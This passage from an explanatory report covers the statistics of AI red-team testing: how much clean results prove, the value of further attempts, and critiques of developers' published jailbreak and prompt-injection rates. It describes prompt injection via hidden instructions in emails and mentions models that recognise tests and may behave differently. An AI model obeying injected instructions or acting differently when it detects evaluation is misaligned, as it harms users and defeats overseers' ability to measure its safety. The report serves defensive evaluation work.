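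| Two or more successes | 25.1% | 19.9 on average | Add the filter | 12 |

The average of the last column, weighted by probability, is 8.0 units. The test therefore saves 2.0 units on average, and is worth running if it costs less than that, including the cost of any delay.

A test of 20 attempts would save 1.1 units, and a test of 500 would save 2.7. Learning θ exactly would save 3.0, so no test of this attack can be worth more than that to this developer.

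The value of a test also depends on the alternatives. If the filter cost 30 units, the 100 attempts would save only about 0.15 units, because they would rarely produce enough successes to justify the filter. If the filter cost 4 units, the attempts would save nothing, because even if none succeeded, the expected loss without the filter would be 5 units, and the developer should still add it. The epistemic uncertainty is the same in all these examples, so a developer can't use its size alone to decide whether to keep testing.

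### Choosing between testing, safeguards, limits and delay

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) similarly matches the remedy to the kind of uncertainty. If a decision is hard because of epistemic uncertainty, more research may help, provided there is enough time and money for it. If it is hard because of chance, the main remedy is better technology. The book's example is a detector that sometimes gives false alarms. Someone who knows the false alarm rate precisely still can't tell whether today's alarm is false, but a more reliable detector would produce fewer false alarms.

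For the known target, the developer can therefore strengthen the safeguards, reduce the number of attempts or accept the risk. Stronger safeguards also help with the uncertain target, though the effect of a new filter is itself uncertain until someone has tested it.

Limiting exposure helps in two ways when θ is uncertain. A cap of 100 attempts reduces the expected number of successes from 10 to one on either target. On the uncertain target, those attempts also provide evidence about θ. Suppose the developer lets the first 100 real attempts through, counts the successes, and adds the filter if there are two or more. The expected loss over all 1,000 attempts is then 8.5 units, including the damage done during the trial. This is better than a private test if running the test would add more than half a unit of loss. The plan works only if the developer can detect successes and one early success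 wouldn't be a disaster.

Delay makes most sense when a release can't be reversed. A company that runs its own model can add a filter after release, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the developer of an open-weight model has to test it before release. Delay only helps if someone uses the extra time to test or improve the safeguards. Otherwise, the forecast on the release date will be the same as before.

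### How much a failed red-team exercise shows

Developers often have to decide after an exercise in which every attack failed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out in July how much evidence such a result carries. The argument compares two hypotheses, that the target's harm rate is elevated (p) or that it is acceptable (half of p). The result of a test changes the odds between them:

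new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the rate is elevated, divided by its probability if the rate is acceptable. For n independent prompts that all fail, it is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Suppose the elevated rate is 1% and the test has 520 prompts, as the widely used AdvBench set does. The ratio is then 0.07, so a clean result divides the odds of elevated risk by about 14. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and someone who began with even odds would still give elevated risk a 44% chance after a clean result.

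Kaur calculates how many prompts a clean result needs for different purposes.

| Purpose of the clean result | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Give a target with the elevated rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

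The required number of prompts grows tenfold whenever the rate falls tenfold. With a practical maximum of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds once the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a result can shift the odds within a given budget, and recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence for harms too rare to test this way.

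The same pattern holds for the uncertain target, where another 100 failed attempts would be much stronger evidence against a 3% success rate than against a 0.1% rate. The chance that θ exceeds 3% would fall from 4.9% to 0.2%, but the chance that it exceeds 0.1% would fall only from 91% to 82%.

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on the stakes. By Kaur's rule, a developer should release only if the likelihood ratio is at most

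1 / (loss ratio × prior odds of elevated risk)

The loss ratio is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. If it is 100 and the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio must fall to 0.01 before release, which takes 915 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 1%. A developer who started with a 10% belief in elevated risk would need about 478. A developer who wants others to accept the result should therefore publish the starting belief.

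Kaur reports that, with 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. Both results are evidence of safety. A single harm favours the acceptable rate because it is fewer than the average of about 2.6 harms expected at that rate and about 5.2 at the elevated rate. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a clean result could outweigh a failure that counts against the target. A reproduced failure also proves that the harm is possible, which no number of clean results can rule out.

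The same reasoning applies to skilled attackers, but a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe targets and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of 9. If another campaign breaks 90% of unsafe targets and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These numbers are illustrative, and the success rate on acceptable targets is particularly hard to estimate, as Kaur acknowledges.

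Testers also have to count a campaign of 100 prompts as one trial if an expert chose each prompt in response to the last answer. To repeat the trial independently, they have to start again with another expert or a fresh random seed. To estimate how often the campaign breaks unsafe targets, Kaur recommends running it on a positive control, a model that testers know to be vulnerable.

A positive control can mislead if the real target behaves differently during tests. If the campaign would break only 50% of unsafe targets that recognise a test, its failure cuts the odds that the target is unsafe by a factor of 1.8 instead of nine. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked signs of test awareness to the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. He or she criticises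 Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits covered the model's own conduct, so the 43% may not apply to attacks, but it is a reason to give clean results less weight.

Kaur's limit applies only when testers count successes in independent trials. Importance sampling can estimate much smaller probabilities, but only for requests that testers already know to try. Kaur similarly argues that a clean result on any test set places no upper limit on the harm rate in real use without some assumption connecting the test prompts to that use.

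### What developers publish

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives two measures for attacks on Beam, the company's first open-weight model. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the break rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, in effect an ASR@200. Attempts rarely succeeded in any area, but the attacker broke fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios and most of the scenarios in other areas.

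Publishing both measures is better than publishing one. If 1% of attempts succeeded and every scenario were equally hard, about 87% of scenarios would break within 200 independent attempts. A break rate of 40% would therefore suggest that some scenarios are much harder than others. But both measures describe what happened in the test, not how uncertain a forecast based on them should be.

That uncertainty depends on the number of scenarios, because under Kaur's rule an attacker that learns from its failures has run only one trial per scenario. The Beam report gives 50 scenarios each for biology and chemistry, but its breakdown by subject adds up to 150 for each. For a break rate of 40%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 scenarios and 4 with 150.

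The report is clearer about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Beam followed the hidden instructions in 3.1% of 949 episodes on one test and 3.6% of 560 on another. With a warning added to its standing instructions, the rates fell to 0.3% and 0.0%. Reflection AI explains that 0.0% means no successes in these episodes, and that the test used one fixed attack. If the 560 episodes were independent, the true rate for that attack could be as high as 0.5%. But the episodes reuse 60 user tasks, so the upper limit is probably higher.

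Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives margins of error for some results but not others. Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of 300 harmful requests about elections, with a margin of ±0.66 points. That range extends above the maximum possible score of 100%, whereas a Wilson interval would run from 98.1% to 99.9%. Perfect scores in the same table have no margin, though a perfect score on 300 requests is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%.

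In the card's test of malicious coding requests, Anthropic ran 61 requests ten times each, and Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time. The table gives no margin of error, which would be about ±2.3 points if every run were independent and about ±7.4 points if all ten runs of a request always had the same result. Anthropic could estimate the actual margin from the runs it already has, so publishing the variance between and within requests would require no new tests.

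In the card, Anthropic also raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Basing this judgement directly on epistemic uncertainty is sensible, but without probabilities a reader can't tell how large the change was.

Risk grows with repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that late-2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Risk can also differ between settings, which a single average would hide. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when the model controlled a graphical interface, the success rate within 200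 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Headlines tend to leave out the remaining uncertainty. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that users will face, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. But they aren't a random sample of next year's attacks, so that limit applies only to attacks like those tested.

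OpenAI's public descriptions of GPT-6 Astra give a forecaster less to work with. *Path to Astra* gives single figures for the cyber jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That gap would be convincing at almost any reasonable sample size. The 91.5% is harder to use in a forecast because its margin of error depends on the number of requests, and would be about ±4 points with 200 independent requests and ±1 point with 2,000. In the model's system card, OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than its predecessor, which is enough to rank the two models but not to calculate expected losses.

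Developers have long omitted sample sizes. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. Anthropic's card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, came close by reporting that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

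Nuclear risk analysts have a more developed way to report uncertainty. The National Academies appendix says that analysts must communicate both kinds to decision-makers, and warns that new information can increase uncertainty by revealing something nobody had considered. Kaplan and Garrick's "probability of frequency" format reports both kinds for accidents. Engineers can also show both in one chart, called a probability box, in which two curves bound the possible distributions of an outcome. The slope of the curves shows the variation due to chance, and the gap between them shows the uncertainty due to missing knowledge.

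AI developers could adopt that format without adopting the nuclear industry's numbers or its confidence in them. Because attackers adapt, the epistemic part needs more frequent revision. Developers would also have to state what result would change their decision, because even a careful interval is of little use to outside readers who don't know which values would have stopped the release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises Anthropic's November card for not specifying what score would have triggered its next biological risk threshold.

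### A filled-in report

This example gives the forecast for the uncertain target before the developer decides on the filter. The test details are invented, and the results follow from the calculations above.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Support chatbot, version live on 1 March, usual filter, temperature 0.7 |
| Event | One run of a fixed attack prompt produces help that two trained reviewers consider usable |
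| Attacker | Can type into the chat window only, and doesn't change the prompt |
| Evidence | No successes in 98 attempts, each in a new conversation with a new random seed |
| Judge | Two people read all 98 responses and agreed on every one |
| Positive control | The same prompt succeeded in 46 of 50 attempts with the filter switched off |
| Starting belief | Flat curve from 0 to 1 |
| Predicted success probability | 1% per attempt |
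| 95% range for θ | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| Variance of one attempt | 0.0099, of which 1% is epistemic |
| Expected exposure | 1,000 attempts, all with the same θ |
| Forecast number of successes | Average 10, standard deviation 10.4, with a 95% chance of 31 or fewer |
| Epistemic share over 1,000 attempts | 91% |
| Chance of at least one success | 91% |
| Chance that θ exceeds the 3% limit | 4.9%, against a maximum of 10% set before the test |
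| Costs | One unit per success, 12 units for the new filter, 0.5 units for 100 more attempts |
| Value of 100 more attempts | 2.0 units before the cost of the test, 1.5 after it |
| Decision | Run 100 more attempts, and add the filter if two or more succeed |
| Not included | Other wordings, new attack methods, changes to the target, undetected judge errors |
| Review date | After the 100 attempts, or as soon as the target changes or someone publishes a new attack |

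A report on a whole set of requests would give the population figures instead of the range for θ. For an attack with adjustable settings, Maple and colleagues also propose reporting a "variant sensitivity measure", which shows how much the results vary between settings, and "union coverage", the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeds.

For the known target, the form would show the same 1% forecast and ten expected successes. The range for θ would have almost no width, the value of more attempts would be zero, and the developer would release the system without the filter.
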